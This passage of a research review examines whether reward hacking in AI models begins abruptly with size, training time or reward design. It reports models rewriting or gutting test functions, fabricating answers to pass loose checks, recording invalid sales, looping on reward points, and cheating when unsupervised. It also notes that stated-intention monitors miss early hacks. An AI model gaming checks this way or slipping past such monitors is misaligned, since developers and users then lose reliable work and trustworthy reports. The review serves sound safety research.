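In the r = 0.5 column, the largest number does not help predict the label, so models have no shortcut to abandon, and the larger ones failed because they did not learn the rule at all. The imbalance seems to have helped larger models start learning a difficult task. This may be why the result differs from the image experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, where balancing the groups helped large models. Chou and Hoang did not test those balancing methods on their task.

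Memory capacity does not explain the difference between one and two layers. A standard transformer layer of this size has about 33,000 weights. Even at 0.785 bits per weight, it could store about 26,000 bits, enough for the 16,384 one-bit labels in the training set. A one-layer model therefore probably had enough capacity to memorise every exception, yet it kept getting them wrong.

The effect of depth also varied between tasks. In one version with three possible labels, a one-layer model succeeded in half its runs, more often than any two-layer model. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the larger model's 30 runs succeeded at r = 0.9, but 15 of those 21 later returned to the shortcut.

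### From memorisation to specification gaming

A trick for fooling a grader usually works on many tasks, so it resembles a shortcut more than a memorised answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared models rewarded for correct mathematics with models rewarded for convincing an AI judge. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size opened a large gap between training and validation reward for the models rewarded for correctness, but only a small one for those rewarded for convincing the judge. Learning to convince the judge, which included hacking it, generalised more easily than learning correct mathematics. Measurements on random labels therefore can't indicate how large a model must be to learn a trick for fooling a grader, or how long learning it takes.

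The idea of comparing learning times may transfer better. Researchers could time how long a model takes to learn a hack when only the hack earns reward, and how long it takes to learn the intended behaviour after they close the loophole. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) does not measure learning times, but its results fit this idea. When models had to infer a rule from examples, shortcut answers were rare for easy rules and much more common for hard ones.

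Such a comparison would also have to include the size of the rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) does this for models that judge whether a program is correct. A model always earns a reward b for the verdict "correct", because no test can confirm it. It earns r for the verdict "buggy", but only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. The model can therefore always earn b by falsely calling a buggy program correct. If a share p of its counterexamples work before reinforcement learning begins, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so the model should stay honest when pr/b is above 1.

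They tested the threshold in seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, and honesty did not collapse in any run above it. Slightly below it, honesty sometimes survived because training improved the model's honest attempts before bluffing replaced them. When rewards for honest attempts were random, with the same average at the start, honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold. This forecast uses a success rate measured before reinforcement learning. A starting rate may be less informative in other settings, since Deng and colleagues found that models with a higher initial rate of hacking did not always reach the onset sooner.

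Capacity does not appear in Bottman and Oblomkov's condition. In one case, extra training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. By their formula, this lowered the ratio r/b needed to keep the model honest from about 1.52 to 1.30, although the number of weights stayed the same.

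## Reward hacking as model size is varied in experiments

The most direct way to study the effect of model size is to vary only the network's size and keep the task and its flawed reward the same. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022, and the idea that reward hacking begins abruptly at a critical size comes largely from their results.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues tested agents in four simulations. In the first, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The third is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, and the fourth is the diabetes simulation. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks. Some give the right goals the wrong weights, some measure a goal by the wrong quantity, and one measures a goal in only part of the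 system.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
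| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Four of the nine cases support a step in reward hacking as networks get larger, and one supports a steady rise. In the other four, larger networks did no worse on the true reward.

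When the proxy is average speed, stopping the merging car can raise it. Suppose 20 cars are on a 900-metre stretch of main road and one is waiting on the ramp. If it merges and everyone slows to 9 metres per second, the average speed is 9 and the average commute is 100 seconds. If it stays put and the others travel at 10 metres per second, the average speed of all 21 cars rises to about 9.5. The other 20 commutes shrink to 90 seconds, but if the stopped car's trip takes more than 300 seconds, the average commute is longer than it would have been with the merge.

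In the COVID case, the proxy covers public health and the economy but omits a political cost that the true reward includes. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did better on health and the economy, and their policy counts as reward hacking only because of the political cost. Pan and colleagues argue that strict rules may cause unrest when the public sees few signs of infection.

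A flawed proxy can be harmless, as it was in the game Riverraid. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger agents shot less but flew more skilfully and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, but Pan and colleagues do not link this to model size.

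### Making an agent stronger without making it larger

Pan and colleagues also varied three other things that make an agent more capable, the first of which was training time. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. The same flaw did not cause a fall when they varied the network's size.

The second was the precision of the agent's actions. They rounded each car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number, then made that number smaller. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant, while the true reward fell. The third was the quality of the agent's observations. When they tested more of the simulated population for COVID, the true reward fell slightly and the proxy reward showed no clear change.

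Longer training and finer steering don't add weights to a network, so a capacity threshold calculated from the number of weights can't explain those declines.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even in agents that hacked, so checking their correlation would not have revealed the danger either. The correlation was negative only when speed replaced commute time.

### What "phase transition" meant

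Pan and colleagues use "phase transition" for a capability threshold at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and its true reward drops sharply. They mark these thresholds with vertical lines on their graphs and describe how behaviour differs on either side. They give no numerical rule for how steep the drop must be, and they don't report how many times they trained each network size.

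A related test in the same paper uses between 10 and 23 trained policies for each of five tasks. One author labelled the policies acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards, and ambiguous policies were left out. Each policy's score is an average over 5 traffic simulations or 32 epidemic simulations. Averaging makes each score more reliable, but it does not show whether a second training run at the same model size would have produced the same behaviour.

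That test was meant to detect hacking by measuring how far a policy's actions differ from those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three main detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

The paper also measures no capacity threshold with which to compare its critical sizes.

### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Researchers have had a similar debate about language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes *emergent abilities* as those that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once size or computation passes some threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying probability of success rises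 smoothly.

For example, if a hack takes ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the hack's success rate rises from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent. Someone who recorded only successful hacks would see almost none at first and then a sudden increase.

Some jumps remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on multiple-choice exams still improved abruptly under two continuous measures when the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain value. The 2025 paper on small transformers reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

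This objection is weak against Pan and colleagues because they plot the average true reward, which is already continuous. The spacing of their network sizes could matter more. If 10 networks are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, each is about twice as large as the one before, so any change that happens gradually within a doubling would look like a jump.

Chance differences between training runs can also produce a sudden jump in performance as model size increases. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, depending on whether they had learned to add longer numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful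 runs rose gradually for the most part, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. With a single run at each size, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the difference between runs was real. They also found that the minimum size for success was three layers when they varied depth, and two attention heads per layer when they varied the number of heads. Typical runs succeeded only in larger models. If hacking behaves the same way, a minimum capacity would mark the size at which a hack becomes possible, but would underestimate the size at which a typical run begins to hack. Song and Ye's capacity forecast for grokking erred in the same direction.

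Reward hacking also varies between runs. In the coding experiments of Deng and colleagues, even five runs of one recipe gave only a rough estimate of when hacking typically begins. If a sweep over model sizes uses one run per size, this variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

### Testing for a real transition

Physicists test whether a steep curve reflects a real transition by repeating the measurement in systems of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. The change becomes sharper as the system grows if the transition is real, and keeps the same width if it is gradual.

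In Cover's formula for the perceptron, the chance that a network with 200 weights can fit random labels falls from 98 to 3 percent as the load α rises from 1.8 to 2.2. With 800 weights, the same fall occurs between 1.9 and 2.1, and with 20,000, between about 1.98 and 2.02. The width of this range is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of weights. If we plot the chance of a fit against (α − 2)√N instead of α, the curves for large networks nearly coincide. This agreement is strong evidence of a transition at α = 2, and it lets researchers estimate where a threshold lies from systems too small to show a true jump.

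To apply the method to reward hacking, researchers would need to vary the size of the task as well as the network. In the highway simulation, for instance, they could double the number of cars and ramps along with the number of weights. They would plot the true reward against the ratio of weights to cars, with many training runs at each point. If the drop in true reward became steeper in larger systems and settled at a fixed ratio, that would be evidence of a real transition. They could then check whether the ratio matched a separately measured capacity threshold.

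Pan and colleagues kept each environment the same size, so their data cannot show whether capacity thresholds predict when specification gaming begins. The more recent experiments on language models have the same limitation.

### Coding models and a possible step

Beigi and colleagues compared models of three sizes, trained on programming problems with exploitable tests. At the end of training, the hack rate was 8 percent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent for the one with 7 billion and 65 percent for the one with 14 billion. They call this pattern "threshold-like".

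The data fit a steady rise as well as they fit a threshold. The hack rate increases by about 18 percentage points per doubling of model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and by 17 points from 7 to 14 billion, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale of size.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A program counts as a hack only if it scores at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones, and cutoffs like these can exaggerate a jump. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model match those for a base model, while the figures for the 14-billion-parameter model match those for a model trained to follow instructions, so some of the increase may come from that extra training. All the models had the same training budget, and the smallest might have started hacking with more training. The study supports a rise in hacking with size, but three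 data points are too few to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual increase.

### Hacking at every size

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid puzzles, into text. Each of the puzzles about flawed objectives has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on two of these puzzles. Before training, all four models scored poorly on both rewards.

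In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns points for each arrow it crosses in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 22 and the hidden reward ended near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to exploration, since the models find the loop immediately and never try a full lap.

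They also had little reward to gain by changing. A much larger model that did complete laps, without any training on the puzzle, had an observed reward of only 24. Boat Race is therefore close to the case where a hack and the intended solution score the same, and the outcome depends on which one the model finds first.

In the other puzzle, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward rose from near zero in the two smallest models to about 10 in the better runs at 7 billion parameters and about 25 at 14 billion. The observed reward also rose, and it stayed about 15 points above the hidden reward at both larger sizes. The 14-billion runs on these two puzzles stopped before training had settled, so the final gap could differ. The results are closest to a flat line, and none of the four curves is flat.

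*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found almost no effect of size on reward hacking. It trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak language model to decide which items on a marking scheme each answer satisfied. A reference panel of judges checked the newly awarded credit and found about 39 percent of it undeserved at the first checkpoint. This share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, even though the larger models gave better answers by the panel's standards.

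### Less hacking in larger multimodal models

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking declined as model size increased. They trained models that take both images and text to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A separate model with 235 billion parameters judged which outputs were hacks.

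| Parameters | Hacks with the form-only reward | Hacks with the keyword reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

With the form-only reward, most of the improvement from increasing model size came below 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, the judge rated 54.9 percent of outputs worse than those from before reinforcement learning. *SpecBench* also reports improvement with size for coding agents. The choice of reward mattered about as much as size did, since the 2-billion model with the keyword reward hacked less than the 4-billion model with the form-only reward.

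The effect of model size on reward hacking can depend on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalized every other response. They compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With GRPO, the hack rate stayed between 48 and 53 percent, and with RLOO it stayed at 67 to 68 percent. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent as the models grew. A forecast based only on model size and data would have been the same for all three algorithms, so it would have been wrong for at least one.

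### Reward models of different sizes

The reward model can vary in size too. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was sound and the other had a flaw that a reward model might miss, such as a made-up authority or polished writing that hides an error.

The smallest model preferred the sound answer in 67.5 percent of pairs and the largest in 79.9 percent, but the best result, 84.1 percent, came from a model with 8 billion parameters. Another model of that size scored 71.8 percent. The models come from several families with different training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. Within one family, accuracy rose from 70.0 percent at 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9 percent at 20 billion. These results are weak evidence that vulnerability declines with size, and no evidence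 of a step or a peak. Liu and colleagues did not train any policies against these reward models, so the results show only which errors are available to exploit.

A correction to the scoring step reduced the errors without changing the models' size. It estimated which directions in a model's internal activity accompanied its mistakes, then made the model's final score less sensitive to those directions. In the smallest model, this raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw from 53 to 86 percent.

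### Could small networks have carried out the hacks?

The networks in these studies differ enormously in size, which may explain some of the disagreement. For the highway task with average speed as the proxy, the trusted policy of Pan and colleagues had a single hidden layer of four units, which may be too few to represent some strategies. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters could store about 5 billion bits, and the Boat Race hack consists of only two alternating moves. Capacity might therefore limit hacking in the four-unit network but almost certainly not in the language model.

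Even in the highway task, the small networks may have been able to block the ramp but never discovered that doing so increased their reward. To test this, researchers could record what the large network does in each situation and train the small one to copy it. If the small network still could not learn to block the ramp, its capacity would be the obstacle. If it copied the behaviour easily, the critical size would depend on how reinforcement learning searches for strategies, so a limit on what the network can fit would not predict it.

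## When reward hacking starts within a training run

A network keeps the same number of weights throughout a training run, so its size alone cannot explain when hacking starts. In several experiments, changing the reward, the tasks or the training history while holding the network fixed shifted the onset a great deal. Researchers have tried several ways to predict the onset.

### Choosing a criterion for onset

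Hacking usually spreads over many steps, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for when it begins. Deng and colleagues place onset at the point where half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of at least 25 percent in two evaluations in a row. *Steering RL Training*, an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, counts a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers in a training step. A model that steadily solves 60 percent of its problems and hacks another 30 percent meets only Beigi's definition, while one that solves 5 percent and hacks 10 percent meets only the one in *Steering RL Training*.

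The studies also use different definitions of a hack. Deng and colleagues count a correct program with a rigged test function as a hack, but *Steering RL Training* does not.

Hacks are harder to recognise when a language model grades open-ended answers against a rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by planting a known bias in the grader. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, which gives the clean reward. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a particular feature, such as self-praise. The total is the proxy reward used in training.

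Onset then requires two conditions at the same step. The average gap between the proxy and clean rewards must reach a cutoff of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so these cutoffs are reached when 16, 20 or 24 percent of answers earn it. The feature must also appear in at least 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent of the answers with nearly the highest proxy scores. Wang and colleagues try all 12 combinations of cutoffs and take the most common result as the onset.

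Neither condition requires the clean reward to fall, although it levelled off or declined in the runs where hacking occurred. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another setting, where cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it dropped in two others.

Outside such experiments, developers have no clean reward to compare with the proxy. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a language-model agent only the training logs and asked it to identify when reward hacking began. Across six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, and most of the error came from one run in which the shortcut spread slowly.

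### Six planted biases

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. They planted four biases in each dataset, one per run, and reward hacking occurred in six of the eight runs.

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
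| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 10 percent of successful answers and 17 percent of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54.

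Within each dataset, reward hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality also reinforces the feature when good answers tend to contain it. When good answers tend to lack it, the clean part of the reward works against the bonus, and the model takes longer to learn that the feature increases its reward.

Six runs is a small sample, and the pattern is weaker across datasets. Hacking began later in the run with the highest odds ratio, 1.09, than in the runs with ratios of 0.91 and 1.02. The ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. Hacking never appeared with blessing phrases in the instruction data or with the fixed format in the health data, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those datasets for the model to find in time.

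In the health runs, hacking began at step 68, 91 or 460, or not at all, depending on which feature earned the bonus. These runs all used the same network and questions, so a forecast based on capacity would have given the same onset for all of them.

The model's abilities affected how quickly a shortcut spread after onset. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded with the fixed format in 66 percent of trials and with the others in at least 95 percent. Use of the fixed format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference.

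### Failed hacks, honest attempts and a rebound

Hacking can also begin, stop and begin again. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but nothing in the prompt asked them to. Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds:

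- **Failed hacking, up to about step 10.** Many attempts replaced the tests from the very beginning. They earned little, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own program could not pass.
- **Honest attempts, from about step 10 to step 25.** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, but few of their programs were correct.
- **Successful hacking, from about step 25.** The models went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that checked nothing. Hacks soon dominated.

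Reward hacking begins at the start of training if attempted hacks count, but after step 25 if the hacks must succeed.

Wu and Tang thought that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from solving problems honestly. In one test, they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still did.

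They also limited the number of correct programs that could influence each training step. Each step had 256 attempts, and the limit ranged from 50 correct programs down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier. This test is more informative about capacity than making the problems easier, which changes the training data and so could change the load, whereas the limit changes neither the problems nor the network.

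The training algorithm, GRPO, helps to explain the effect. It adjusts each attempt's reward by subtracting the average for all attempts at the same problem and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that one of 16 attempts is a hack that earns 3.5 points and the rest earn 0.5. The hack's adjusted score is about 3.9. If eight of the other attempts are correct and also earn 3.5, the hack's score is only about 0.9. GRPO therefore reinforces the hack more than four times as strongly when no honest attempt succeeds.

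The order of the problems may matter for the same reason. Deng and colleagues found that reward hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. Four orders of the same problems, chosen with their simulator, delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 percent.

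Two models of similar size can also start hacking at very different times. *Steering RL Training* used a similar loophole, problems of the same difficulty and the same learning rate as Wu and Tang, but its model, Qwen3-4B, took about 80 to 100 steps to start hacking. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of attempts, whereas Wu and Tang's model, Phi-4-mini, tried often from the first step.

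Wu and Tang measured hack rates after training of 79 percent for Qwen3-4B and 75 percent for Qwen3-8B. Doubling the number of parameters therefore made little difference to the final rate, but Wu and Tang do not report whether it changed when hacking began.

### A precursor that can be measured during training

Beigi and colleagues made the most developed attempt to detect hacking before it becomes common, by questioning partly trained models. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with three known exploits. At each checkpoint, they asked the model about the same set of programs, which pass the flawed tests but fail the complete ones. Their three questions covered correctness, acceptance by the tests and the exploit.

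Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers received at least 4. It therefore measures whether the model can recognise and explain a hack, not whether it will choose one.

The three abilities appeared in order. The model's judgements of correctness passed a fixed cutoff near step 27, its predictions about the tests near step 47 and its explanations of exploits near step 103. The combined probe score crossed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The length of that lead depends partly on the choice of cutoffs. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 cutoff descriptive, though they report the same order with nearby values.

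The forecast was tested on 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. These were grouped by probe score and current hack rate, and the hack rate was checked again 20 steps later.

| Probe score | Later hack rate if now below 5% | Later hack rate if now between 5% and 15% | Later hack rate if now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

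A model that rarely hacked but had a high probe score was thus at greater risk than one that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. However, the comparison does not control for training step. The score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the score may seem useful partly because it identifies later checkpoints.

Beigi and colleagues then changed the reward partway through training. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model moved to the remaining one, and its ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more. When they switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the probe score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had the same number of weights both times, so the difference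 came from what it had already learned.

Some evidence suggests that what the probe measures is part of the mechanism behind reward hacking. Removing the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But it also increased ordinary failures, so it did not simply turn hacks into honest solutions.

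The results extend to several models but not beyond programming. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had similar probe scores and hack rates. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely hacked and also had a low score. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in this comparison, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 48 percent, so recognising exploits did not always lead to using them. The method also needs examples of hacks, which developers may not have for loopholes they have not yet discovered.

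In a training run for its o3 model, OpenAI found that later checkpoints increasingly sided with a grader when the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. This tendency is related to reward hacking but is not hacking itself, so the measurement does not show when hacking began.

### When reinforcement learning fails to produce hacking

Some models barely learn to hack even when researchers try to make them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers varied the training settings, the mixture of exploits and the number of turns, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly asked for hacks. In one example run, the gap between results on the flawed tests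 and on the secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Ability does not explain this difference, since both models found exploits about equally often when asked.

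Other experiments show that Qwen3 models can learn to hack through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B did so in every unmodified run of *Steering RL Training*, where one loophole worked on every problem. EleutherAI's exploits differed between problems, and its researchers suspect that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two larger models from other families, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, learned to hack even in varied environments.

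When hacking starts also depends on chance, because a model must produce a hack before training can reinforce it. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09 percent, a step with 256 independent attempts has a 21 percent chance of containing at least one hack or attempted hack, and a step with 1,024 has a 60 percent chance. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that sampling more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier.

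### Other early-warning signals

Forecasting would be easier if developers could measure the hack rate while it was still tiny. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to do this by starting the model's reasoning with words that might lead to a hack. The researchers measure how often the model then hacks, and multiply by the probability that it would have written those words itself. If the model would write an opening one time in a million and hacks half the time after it, that opening adds one in two million to the estimated rate.

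At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, whereas direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful than the estimate, and perfectly separated the exploits that would become common from those that would not. But this test had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models never trained on exploits. EleutherAI considers the test too easy. The test also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

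The estimates were too low because the first hacks often involved no reasoning about exploits. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning in 62.5 percent of the 56 hacks contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Later, the share was 17 percent of 192 hacks. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change. At step 40, their model's reasoning treated 82 percent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions, but by step 200 this had fallen to 14 percent. A monitor that looks for stated intentions may therefore miss the first hacks.

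Measuring a model's internal activity does not always detect reward hacking better than simply checking its output. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, both methods detected hacks almost perfectly in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. This model learned only obvious hacks, so the result may not apply to subtler ones.

A different signal comes from ecology and climate science. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If a fraction a of each disturbance remains after one step, the disturbance halves in one step when a = 0.5 and in almost seven steps when a = 0.9. A rising a can therefore warn of a coming change. Systems that jump between two stable states by chance may give no such warning.

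*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applies this idea to the hack rate and reports warnings 700 to 2,800 steps ahead with no false alarms. The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The paper lists one onset at step 8,000 and no hacking within 10,000 steps under other conditions, but the training runs it describes lasted 50 or 3,000 steps. With rewards based only on final answers, the method caught just a third of the onsets. It also needs a reliable measure of the hack rate.

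### How these predictors compare with a capacity threshold

A useful predictor would be available before training, work on more than one task, and reflect something that causes hacking. No current candidate clearly meets all three criteria.

| Predictor | Available before training? | Evidence of transfer | Link to a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity threshold | Yes | None for the onset of hacking | Limits what the network can fit |
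| Odds ratio | Not as tested, since it uses the first 60 steps | Same direction on two datasets | Training for quality may also reinforce the shortcut |
| Supply of correct solutions | Partly, from the model's starting success rate | Two models, programming only | Limiting correct solutions brings hacking forward |
| Probe score | No | Several models and exploits, programming only | Removing related activity reduces hacking |
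| Simulator of Deng and colleagues | Yes, after smaller training runs | New model size and training settings, same problems | Models how rewarded attempts affect other problems |

The simulator is the closest to a practical forecast. Its ten training runs with a small model took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, and developers can then use it to compare many training plans. Its average error of 11.3 percent makes it look slightly more accurate than it is, because one of the eight plans has an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never became dominant and the onset was set to the last step by convention. Without that plan, the average is 12.9 percent, still well below the 26.9 percent for estimates from five real runs.

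The simulator also needs training runs on the same set of problems, so it cannot yet make forecasts for a new task. Song and Ye's timescale crossing for grokking has the same limitation.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on flaws in the reward. Theory can sometimes turn such dynamics into a threshold that does not involve capacity. In *Rate or Fate?*, a model of reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker, the critical quantity is

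J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

When J is above zero, training drives out wrong answers, and the checker's errors only slow this process. A developer could estimate J before training from a sample of answers with known quality. But the average J may be above zero even if the checker has a loophole. If the checker accepts every instance of one particular hack, J for that hack cannot be above zero, however well the checker handles other mistakes.

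## Specification gaming in frontier models of different capability

Most of the training experiments above used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, are generally much larger, and outside researchers can usually test them only after training. Two evaluations from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether more capable models game more. In one, training models to reason made them game more often, while in the other, more capable models gamed less.

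### Before and after reasoning training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. They tested models in eight settings. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, the file describing one of a data-entry agent's tasks is empty, but the agent can pass a loose automatic check by making up an answer. In two programming settings, one test expects a wrong output, so only an incorrect program can pass every test.

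One study compared four pairs of openly available models, in which the second model was made by training the first further: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3 32B. The further training included reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming, which teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. In all four pairs, the second model's rate of gaming was higher than the first's, by 32 to 170 percent. The rate rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings, to about four times the original rate, and by 43 percent in the others.

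The two models in each pair should have the same parameter count, so a capacity threshold calculated from that count would predict no difference between them.

Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because before reasoning training some models made too little progress in settings such as data entry to have a chance to game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned specific exploits during training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. They also leave open whether the rate of gaming rises smoothly during training or jumps at certain points.

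*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and R1-Zero, a version of V3 trained by reinforcement learning, on multi-step tasks that require software tools. The rate of specification gaming was 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a 23-fold difference, compared with a 56 percent increase from V3 to R1 in the eight settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that such rates depend on the tasks and the model family, and does not infer a general effect of scale from them.

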